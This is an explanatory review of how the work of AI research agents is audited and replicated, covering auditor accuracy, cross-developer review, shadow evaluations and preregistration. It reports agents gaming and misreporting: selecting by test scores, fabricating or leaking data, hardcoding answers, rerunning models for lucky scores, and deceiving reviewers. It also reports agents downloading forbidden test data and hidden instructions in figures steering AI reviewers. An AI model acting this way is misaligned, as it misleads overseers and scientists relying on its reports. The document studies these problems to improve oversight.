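Agents that replicate a paper need their own rules because the paper contains the results they are meant to reproduce. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) presents a workflow with such rules. The agent lists the paper's claims and writes a rule for accepting each one before it judges the result. It must link each output to a successful run and to the passages or equations that justify the method, and failed runs stay in the record.

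The workflow stores the paper's figures separately and rejects any output with the same fingerprint as one of them. This catches an exact copy, but changing a single pixel would give the copy a new fingerprint. Linking each output to a run and a method makes that kind of copying harder, though Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that it is still possible.

Hans and Bilionis had Codex with GPT-5.4 replicate four papers three times each, without the original code. All 12 attempts finished and the workflow accepted all 158 results, but the agent had chosen both the claims and the acceptance rules. For one paper, it chose 8 claims in two attempts and 25 in the third. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed thresholds to 39 numerical results, two that the workflow had accepted failed. One had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

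None of the papers was known to be wrong, so the perfect record doesn't show whether the workflow would reject a false result. The prompts also told the agent to continue until every claim matched. An agent that keeps adjusting its method until it gets the published number may succeed by luck or a shortcut. Hiding the expected number from the replicator, as MechEvalAgent does by withholding the report, makes a match more convincing.

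### What a failed replication means

A replication can fail because the claim is false, the description is incomplete or the replicator isn't good enough. How much a failure should lower confidence in the claim depends on how often the replicator succeeds with true results. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before the attempt, and $r$ the replicator's success rate on true claims. If false claims never replicate, the probability that the claim is true after a failure is:

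$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 70%. When Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents papers without code, the best agent replicated 15% of them. If that is roughly its success rate on true claims, a failure lowers the probability only from 70% to 66%. A failure by a replicator that succeeds on 95% of true claims would lower it from 70% to 10%.

The best way to find out whether the replicator is at fault is to have it reproduce a similar method that is known to work, such as the paper's baseline. If it can't reproduce that either, its failure with the new method is weak evidence against the claim. A second replicator also helps, but two agents built on the same model may misread the paper in the same way.

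Missing details are common even in good papers. One of the papers that Hans and Bilionis used gives the equations for an example but not the amount of noise added to the data. A replicator can try several reasonable values or ask the authors. If the result appears only with some of those values, the description was incomplete and the claim may be narrower than it looked. The replicator should then confirm any success with new random seeds.

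If the original code is available, a checker can run it and then move its parts into the replication one at a time until the published result appears. The part that makes the difference usually reveals the cause:

| Result of a further test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The replicator can't reproduce the baseline either | Weak replicator |
| The result appears after adding a legitimate step that the paper left out | Incomplete description |
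| The result appears only with a faulty part, such as one that leaks test data | False claim |
| The result appears only with a smaller dataset than the paper describes | Silent substitution, so the claim is untested at full size |
| Capable replicators reproduce the baseline but never the gain, whatever reasonable settings they try | Probably a false claim |

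## Auditors: people, language models and agents that run code

Most checks produce results that an auditor must interpret. A number that matches no log may be fabricated or may reflect a formatting problem, and a replication can fail for several reasons. The auditor may be a person, a language model that reads the documents, or an agent that also runs code. The verdict depends heavily on how much of the evidence the auditor can examine.

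### Faults that a paper doesn't reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. They invented a task so that neither system could have learned the answers in training. Each example was a sequence of colored shapes, and a model had to learn a hidden rule for which sequences to accept, such as those with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

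Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems used test scores to choose which result to report. They took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all put them in the same order, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist chose the one with the best validation score in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. In 49% of trials after the reversal, it chose the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score. Readers could not detect this use of test scores from a paper that described only the chosen experiment.

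In another experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which should limit accuracy to about 80% or 70% in an honest test. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, though it hadn't trained on the test data. In several runs, it had used a small sample of the data or made up its own dataset, and some of the papers didn't mention this.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each one.

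| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone barely helped. Liu and colleagues cite figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, which come from a later version of the study, published in 2026, and support the same conclusion.

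Even with the code and logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. Its task was also easier than most audits, because its instructions named the fault to look for and the researchers had planted some of the faults. A current model would probably do better, though it would still need the code and logs to find faults that leave no trace in the paper.

### How access to the files changes a review

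In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer scored the manuscripts on a ten-point scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper and its files together.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score from the manuscript | Average score with the files | Papers that didn't match their files |
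|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Reviewers who saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's. When reviewers could also open the files, scores dropped and the gap almost disappeared. The two kinds of review also used different reviewers and instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

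The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at judging human work. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that the ICLR conference had accepted and 5.34 to papers it had rejected, a gap of only 0.25 points. The gap in the human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, though this comparison favors the humans because the conference relied on their scores to choose the papers.

Some reviewers that read only text accept papers with no experiments behind them. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which agents wrote papers around fabricated results, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the systems raised concerns about integrity but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance.

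Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured the effect of access more directly by giving the same auditor a report with and without the records behind it. They took 50 claims from their research agent's work on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They did this five times with different sets of alterations. They scored the auditor with F1, which penalizes both missed alterations and false accusations:

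$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of altered claims the auditor flagged, $FP$ the number of sound claims it flagged, and $FN$ the number of altered claims it missed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the alterations.

How the records are organized also matters. Queen and colleagues repeated the test on the records of two other systems. In the records of one, Kosmos, they raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the other system's records, they deleted a warning that the system had used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, because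 the evidence was spread across separate experiments. These comparisons favor DiscoveryAgent, whose designers built its records for auditing, but the failures suggest that a complete archive isn't enough if the relevant file is hard to find.

### Turning criticisms into tests

An auditor that can run code can also test whether a suspected fault changes the result. The largest trial of this was part of "A Society of AI Scientists," a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes its methods and results. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used language models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so that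 other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. This supports the reported numbers, but it doesn't show that the experiments behind them were sound.

In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions discussed the limitation, but the referees could not distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one, which gives authors a reason not to disclose weaknesses.

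Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, its agent editor read the code behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

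After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the authors had deposited. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120), so the referees had underrated those 24. Several of the 101 decisive criticisms may have concerned the same study, so there may be fewer than 101 faulty studies. A script can also contain bugs, so someone should check it before rejecting a paper because of its result.

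The study also gave 21 text-only AI judges a simple check that used text with its words scrambled, and all of them failed. That is a reason for caution about the study's own finding on rigor. In a blinded comparison, two Gemini models scored 202 agent papers about two points out of ten higher for rigor than similar human preprints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that agents "produce rigorous scientific research." But the Gemini judges also read only the text, and Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory.

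### Misread null results

The agents were much worse at interpreting numbers than at reporting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose the land-use agent measures a gain of 0.5 points from its new training schedule, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.7. An abstract that claims "the schedule has no effect on accuracy" is wrong, because the interval includes gains large enough to matter. A provenance check would pass this claim, since every number in the paper is right, so an auditor has to compare the wording with the interval.

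Recomputing a result also doesn't help when the data record an equipment fault. Some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, and described the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Anyone who redrew the plot from the saved files would have got the same plot. The auditor needed to open the individual outputs and notice that they were error messages.

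### Helping people find errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent could help human reviewers. They generated a paper from one of their system's projects and planted errors in it that misrepresented the project's code or logs. Eight people each had up to an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the project's saved records and an audit agent that could search them.

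| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper's claim that audit agents helped scientists find 14 times as many valid errors is based on 14 findings in one group and one in the other. If the group with one had found a second, the ratio would have been seven. The findings that weren't counted as valid may also include real errors that nobody planted. The benefit still looks large, but only the group with the agent had the records, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The planted errors also suited the agent, because it could search the logs and should therefore be good at finding claims that contradict them.

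People can correct the agent too. One participant pointed to a figure that explained an apparent statistical inconsistency, and the agent withdrew its accusation.

Outside the study, an audit agent found that the research system had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team restored the project to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the sandbox and repeated the later work. Without saved checkpoints, they might have had to start again.

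### Why many flags are false

An auditor can be good at spotting errors and still flag more sound results than bad ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 results, of which 4% are bad, and it catches 90% of the bad results but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 36 bad results and 48 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound results | 48 | 912 | 960 |
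| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 flags, or 43%, are correct. The false alarm rate is low, but there are 24 times as many sound results as bad ones. In general, if $b$ is the share of results that are bad, $t$ is the share of bad results that the auditor catches, and $f$ is the share of sound results that it flags, then:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

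The share of flags that are right therefore depends on how often the agent being audited produces bad results. If 20% of the results were bad, the same auditor would raise 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right.

Less accurate auditors do much worse. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78.3% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of sound ones when it had code and logs. If 4% of results were bad, only about 10% of its flags would be correct. When it had only the paper, it caught 47.0% and wrongly flagged 44.3%, so about 4% of its flags would be correct, which is no better than picking results at random.

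Accuracy is a misleading measure when bad results are rare. In the example with 1,000 results, the auditor gives the right verdict on 948, but an auditor that approved everything would be right on 960 and catch none of the bad ones. Teams should instead report how many bad results an auditor catches and how many sound ones it flags.

A flag is best used as a reason to investigate, for example by writing a script that tests the criticism. Investigating the 84 flagged results takes far less work than investigating all 1,000, but it won't find the four bad results that the auditor approved. Those are hard to find by sampling, because people who checked 100 of the 916 approved results at random would have only about a 37% chance of finding even one. Planting errors is a more practical way to estimate how much an auditor misses, though the estimate is optimistic.

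### Auditors from another developer

A second auditor could reduce the number of missed errors, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also caught 90% of bad results and its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's, it would probably catch all four that the first one missed. But if either auditor can flag a result and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of false alarms rises from 48 to about 94.

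Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, argue that the auditor should come from a different developer than the agent it checks. The best evidence for this is self-preference: in one set of experiments, language models recognized their own writing and rated it more highly. Dong and Chen point out that later work weakened this finding. Much of the preference reflected real differences in quality, and only about half of the significant cases remained when the tests hid who wrote each text. They call it a conjecture that similar models also share blind spots. Models from different developers may share them too, because they probably learn from much of the same public text.

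CrossAudit therefore doesn't rely on the auditor alone. Ordinary scripts first check things like units and missing records, and no model can overrule a failure. The auditor can block work only by citing a rule from a human-written rulebook. It reads the submitted files but not the research agent's prompts or reasoning, which might persuade it. If the two agents still disagree after three rounds, a person decides.

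Dong and Chen tested models from two developers as auditors on 30 pieces of work with 43 planted defects. The trial was supposed to be blind, but an audit of their repository by another developer's model showed that it was not. From the corrected results, they conclude that the two developers' models interpreted the same rulebook differently. They do not conclude that either was the better auditor.

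*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system with a similar arrangement. By default, a Claude model does the research and a GPT model reviews it, or the other way round. The reviewer gets the location of the files instead of a summary, because a summary could pass on the first model's misunderstandings. The two models can repeat the review and revision several times until the work scores more than 6 out of 10. Yang, Li and Li warn that an agent will deceive the reviewer in various ways to raise its score quickly. At the end, a reviewer with no memory of the earlier discussion therefore compares the numerical claims in the agent's paper with the raw results.

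The material under review can also manipulate the auditor. Torres (2026) mentions in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that instructions hidden in published figures can steer AI reviewers. The same issue summarizes a scientist's account of a protein design competition in which a separate reviewing agent helped but missed errors because the agents shared assumptions.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested auditors from three model families. In a pilot, they gave agents 12 scientific machine learning tasks with the original code and data, and found severe cheating on five. The agents had reported only favorable subsets, used test data, changed the metric or typed in results. For the main study, the team kept the test data away from the research agents. A separate agent computed the scores, and a third agent looked for misconduct and found none.

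The usual auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models under test, so Zhong and colleagues had three different agents audit half of the runs again. Every verdict agreed. This agreement alone is weak evidence that the runs were clean, because auditors that never flagged anything would also agree. The pilot runs gave a more informative test, in which auditors from all three families flagged every known case of cheating, but the cases were few and severe. If each of the five tasks contributed one case, a perfect record would still be compatible with an auditor that catches only 55% of such cheating.

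### How much the verdict depends on the judge

The choice of judge can change a study's results as much as the choice of research agent. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 032* of the same newsletter that AI models' review recommendations varied by a factor of six on the same papers. In *FabScore*, Codex found almost twice as many confirmed fabrications as Claude Code in the same 30 papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge was more lenient than the first.

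Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this problem. Dong and Chen cite an evaluation of 21 AI judges in which two gave very consistent verdicts but were severely biased toward answers in a particular position. Asking such a judge again would mostly repeat the same errors.

A comparison between research agents should therefore use one judge with fixed instructions, preferably not built on any of the models under test. The team also needs a set of sound and faulty results in which people have already identified the faults, to measure how often the judge misses faults or raises false alarms. The team should repeat this measurement whenever it changes the judge.

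### Reviewing thousands of submissions

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a competition that required both automated and human review at scale. Participants trained a small language model to predict text as well as possible. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

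On some days the organizers received hundreds of submissions, too many to inspect by hand while keeping the leaderboard up to date. OpenAI built a bot based on Codex that monitored new submissions and flagged some for people to review. The organizers also reproduced every submission on the main leaderboard and confirmed that it had set a record when it arrived. OpenAI gives no error rates for the bot, but these checks limited the harm from its mistakes, since a false record that it missed would still have to pass a re-run.

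Retraining each model took little computing time. Ten minutes on eight processors is about 1.3 processor-hours, so re-running 2,000 submissions would take about 2,700 processor-hours. But a re-run can't determine whether a method follows the rules. One valid submission kept adjusting its model during the test, using only passages it had already scored. If it had adjusted to each passage before scoring it, the model would have learned the text it was about to predict. Each version would reproduce its own score on a re-run, so a reviewer had to read the code to check which step came first.

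Coding agents also spread one another's mistakes. When a submission that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its idea and developed it further. Bad results in such a competition therefore come in groups, unlike the independent errors in the example with 1,000 results. This can save reviewers time, because once they reject an idea they can search for every submission that uses it. But a bot that fails to recognize an invalid idea the first time will probably approve the copies too.

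## Research questions with no reference answer

Every entry in Parameter Golf had to predict the same text under the same limits, so the organizers could check a record by retraining one model. Many research projects have no such common test because they aim to change something that a frozen pipeline holds fixed, and the pipeline can check less of a project's result as the project changes more.

### What novelty removes

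Suppose the land-use agent collects photographs of a region that the old dataset left out. The locked scorer can still compute accuracy on this new dataset, but nobody has published a baseline score for it or checked its labels. The agent may also have picked photographs that suit its method.

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, so an agent might propose a new metric that penalizes confusing forest with city more than confusing forest with scrub. People can test whether the agent's code follows that definition, but they have no existing score for judging whether the definition is a good one.

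A pipeline that fixes the number of passes through the data makes training methods comparable, but it excludes new methods that need more passes. If the team unlocks that setting, a gain may come from the extra computing rather than the method itself.

Claims about models much larger than the ones tested often take too much compute to check directly. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a model ten times larger with ten times the data needs about 100 times the compute. Re-running the experiment at its original size can confirm the small-scale result, but not the claim about larger models.

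Some conclusions depend on interpretation. Two experts can accept every measurement in a study and still disagree about whether a model "understands" rivers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. The difference is a matter of degree. Even a seemingly crisp task, such as searching a model for bad behavior, requires someone to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

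### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two open questions. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had that paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

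Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The research question in one was whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behavior, consists of traits that people can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights. The task in the other was to build a detector that raises an alarm when TabPFN, a model for tabular data, becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without the correct answers for that data.

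Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with web access, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and six days to work, including a one-day extension. People also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the research.

The engineering was sound. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents also supplied code to reproduce their results, so a checker who re-ran it and traced where the results came from would probably have found little wrong.

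The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. The persona agent had picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful," and its results did not extend to a set of ten. It measured a trait mainly by the share of a model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure "potentially circular" because the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait. A locked scorer would have counted the words correctly but would not have addressed this possible circularity.

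The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example." It is the same kind of mistake as the misread null results in the study of 936 agents, but with a broader claim.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. A reference pipeline, even with a complete run log and automatic rule checks, could have caught only parts of them:

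| Failure | Example | What a pipeline could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes research publishable | The agents dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. | Too few runs to support a negative result, but not the poor choice of data |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. | Nothing |
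| Failure to abandon a dead end | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never started afresh, with over 100 hours left. | Nothing |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. | The unspent credits, but not a better use for them |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit. | Breaches of rules that a program can test |

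Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent found a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them toward sweeping negative conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the reviewers' objections are specific enough for other experts to judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report a similar result in *Into the Unknown*,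 which uses scientists' written criteria instead of reference answers. None of its 135 submissions met all the requirements.

### Gains in other settings and at other scales

A team can keep more of the reference pipeline when the research question is narrower. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent tries to improve one component, such as an optimizer, and the benchmark tests the new version in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Agents cannot change the scoring code, and a limit on parameters stops them from winning with a bigger model. When the researchers removed that limit, some oversized submissions beat the best human method.

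Lyu and colleagues accepted a task only if they could reproduce the published performance of every baseline using the edits the agent was allowed to make. They set the limits on edits just wide enough for the established methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it could exclude a new method that needs a change no earlier method required.

On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores $S_k$ in the $K$ settings:

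$$S_{\text{task}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k\right)^{1/K}$$

A method that scores 60, 60 and 10 in three settings gets 33 overall, where an ordinary average would give 43, so a failure in one setting lowers the overall score more, even when the other two results are strong.

The best of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, while the best human methods averaged 42.6. The human average is below 50 partly because different baselines won in different settings. The agent beat the human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization. These models are now old, so the evidence on whether gains transfer is more useful than the ranking.

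That evidence is mixed. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others. For most models, the gap between that setting and the rest shrank from the agent's first proposal to its final one, so improvements usually carried over. The team also tried heavier searches with one of the three settings hidden. They ran an evolutionary search and, on two tasks, trained a model further on feedback from its experiments. Scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. The first comparison may have been easier because the agents seem to have received scores for all the settings. A team that wants to know whether a gain is general should keep at least one setting out of the search.

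Agents were also poor at using small experiments to predict the results of larger ones. On five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide a compute budget among models of 51 to 345 million parameters before submitting a method. Only GPT-5.4 did better this way than under the fixed procedure.

When a task was too expensive to run at full size, Lyu and colleagues shrank it only to a size at which the existing baselines still ranked in their published order. This is a sensible test of a small-scale pipeline, but it covers only the existing baselines, and a new method may gain or lose more from scale than they do.

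### Known answers inside a new experiment

When a project has no reference answer, a team can still include cases whose results it knows in advance. For a detector like the one in the TabPFN task, the controls could include data altered so that the model's accuracy collapses and data altered harmlessly, for example by changing the units. A sound detector should flag only the first. Such controls also make negative results more informative, because a team can't conclude that a small natural effect is absent if its method misses a large planted one.

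Planted effects tend to be easier to find than natural ones. The TabPFN agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a harmful shift above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing scores 0.50, so the detector lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

A control must also rule out the right alternative explanation. The persona agent found that training a model toward the same trait several times changed its weights in similar directions, and used random directions as a control. Africa pointed out that the experiment also needed a model trained on general instructions. Without one, nobody can tell whether the pattern comes from the trait or from fine-tuning of any kind.

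### Running the baseline in the same code

A new dataset has no published baseline score, but the team can run the old method on it with the same code and hardware as the new method. This is probably the most useful substitute for a reference answer, since most claims in machine learning are comparisons. In the persona project, the agent eventually gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the agent's main claim.

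The team should run the baseline from its released code where that exists. The TabPFN agent wrote its own version of an existing detector, D3M, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison between the two versions, because beating a weak copy would prove little. The team should also give the agent's method and the baseline the same number of tuning runs. An agent that adjusts its own method 100 times and runs the baseline once will often find a gain that would disappear if the baseline were better tuned.

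### Recording predictions before the run

An agent that chooses the metric or the data can try many options and report the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about studies that use AI agents as subjects, where trying another version takes almost no effort. Five prompts, four models, three temperature settings and three ways of reading the answers give 180 versions of one experiment. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about nine would show an effect that didn't exist.

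Recording the plan first limits this freedom and lets readers see departures from the plan and allow for them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a test of a system that picks its own research questions. The team first recorded a fingerprint of every file, the resource limits and a rule to report every run it started. It later added a run whose result it had already seen and ended the series one run early, which it reported as a deviation.

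In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before training, the agent described its method in a short paper with no results, and the system locked the paper. A second model rejected the method if the code did not match the paper.

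This stops an agent from inventing a new rationale after seeing a score, but it doesn't stop repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. A plan should therefore also set the number of runs in advance. Recording a prediction also doesn't guarantee a strong experiment. In the shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses but tested them with too little data.

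### Building the pipeline twice

Two people or agents can also implement the experiment independently from the same plan. If their results differ by more than the noise floor, either one pipeline has a fault or the plan is ambiguous. Agreement is weak evidence that the results are correct if both would make the same mistakes.

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that programs written separately by AI agents often fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study in which 27 people each wrote the same program, but used AI agents instead of people. The agents produced 48 versions that passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of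 the specification. The people in the 1986 study also made correlated errors.

Ron and colleagues still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, the share was below 30%. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but it falls far short of guaranteeing correct results.

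Shared faults make pipelines more likely to be wrong together. Suppose two pipelines each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their faults are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a fault in their common plan, both are wrong about 3.5% of the time, and adding more pipelines with the same plan can never bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 3%.

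In research, a shared fault is especially likely to be in the metric. If the plan tells two teams to measure cheerfulness with the same word list, both will get the same circular result.

### Confirming the result at larger scale

A result that holds on a larger model is some evidence that the method scales. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The team then tried the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held for all ten problems studied. The agents had optimized for three to five benchmarks per problem, and when the team had them optimize for only one, the result did not generalize.

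The side effects were less clear. Chen and colleagues checked whether models kept their general abilities, but the checks could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and every drop was small enough to pass. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 tries. Some of the methods started from the same model, so the results weren't fully independent, but a real decline seems likely.

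Testing an idea on a modestly larger model also leaves a large gap to production scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas, which came from experiments with models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the idea badly, so the test doesn't settle whether it works at that scale.

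Changing the subject can matter as much as changing the size. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents' second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on code.

### Errors that survive every substitute

A project could use all five substitutes, with controls that pass, a fair baseline, a prediction that comes true, and two pipelines that agree at two scales, and still have a metric that doesn't capture what people care about. Somebody has to judge whether the metric does. Bowkis and colleagues think that people are unreliable at some of these judgments, and that training on human approval will leave agents with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

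Errors can also arise when people combine results. If five independent studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. But if all five use a benchmark that has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five are misleading is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in research done by AI agents, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. An agent that wanted to deceive its overseers would also have more opportunity to do so in work that depends on judgment.

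### Scorable research or open research

One response is to give agents only questions that a pipeline can score. The results can be impressive. Wen and colleagues' agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{new method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

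Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents found several ways to exploit the scoring, so they still needed oversight, but people could detect those exploits and test the ideas on new data. Ding and colleagues likewise observe that the AI discoveries easiest to audit came from systems with an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs.

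The case for open research is that many important questions can't be scored yet, and weaker checks can still be useful. Even the rejected persona paper found that a model can pick up the style of a misaligned model without taking misaligned actions, which its reviewer considered significant. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical safety research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But expert review is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed specialists and days of work.

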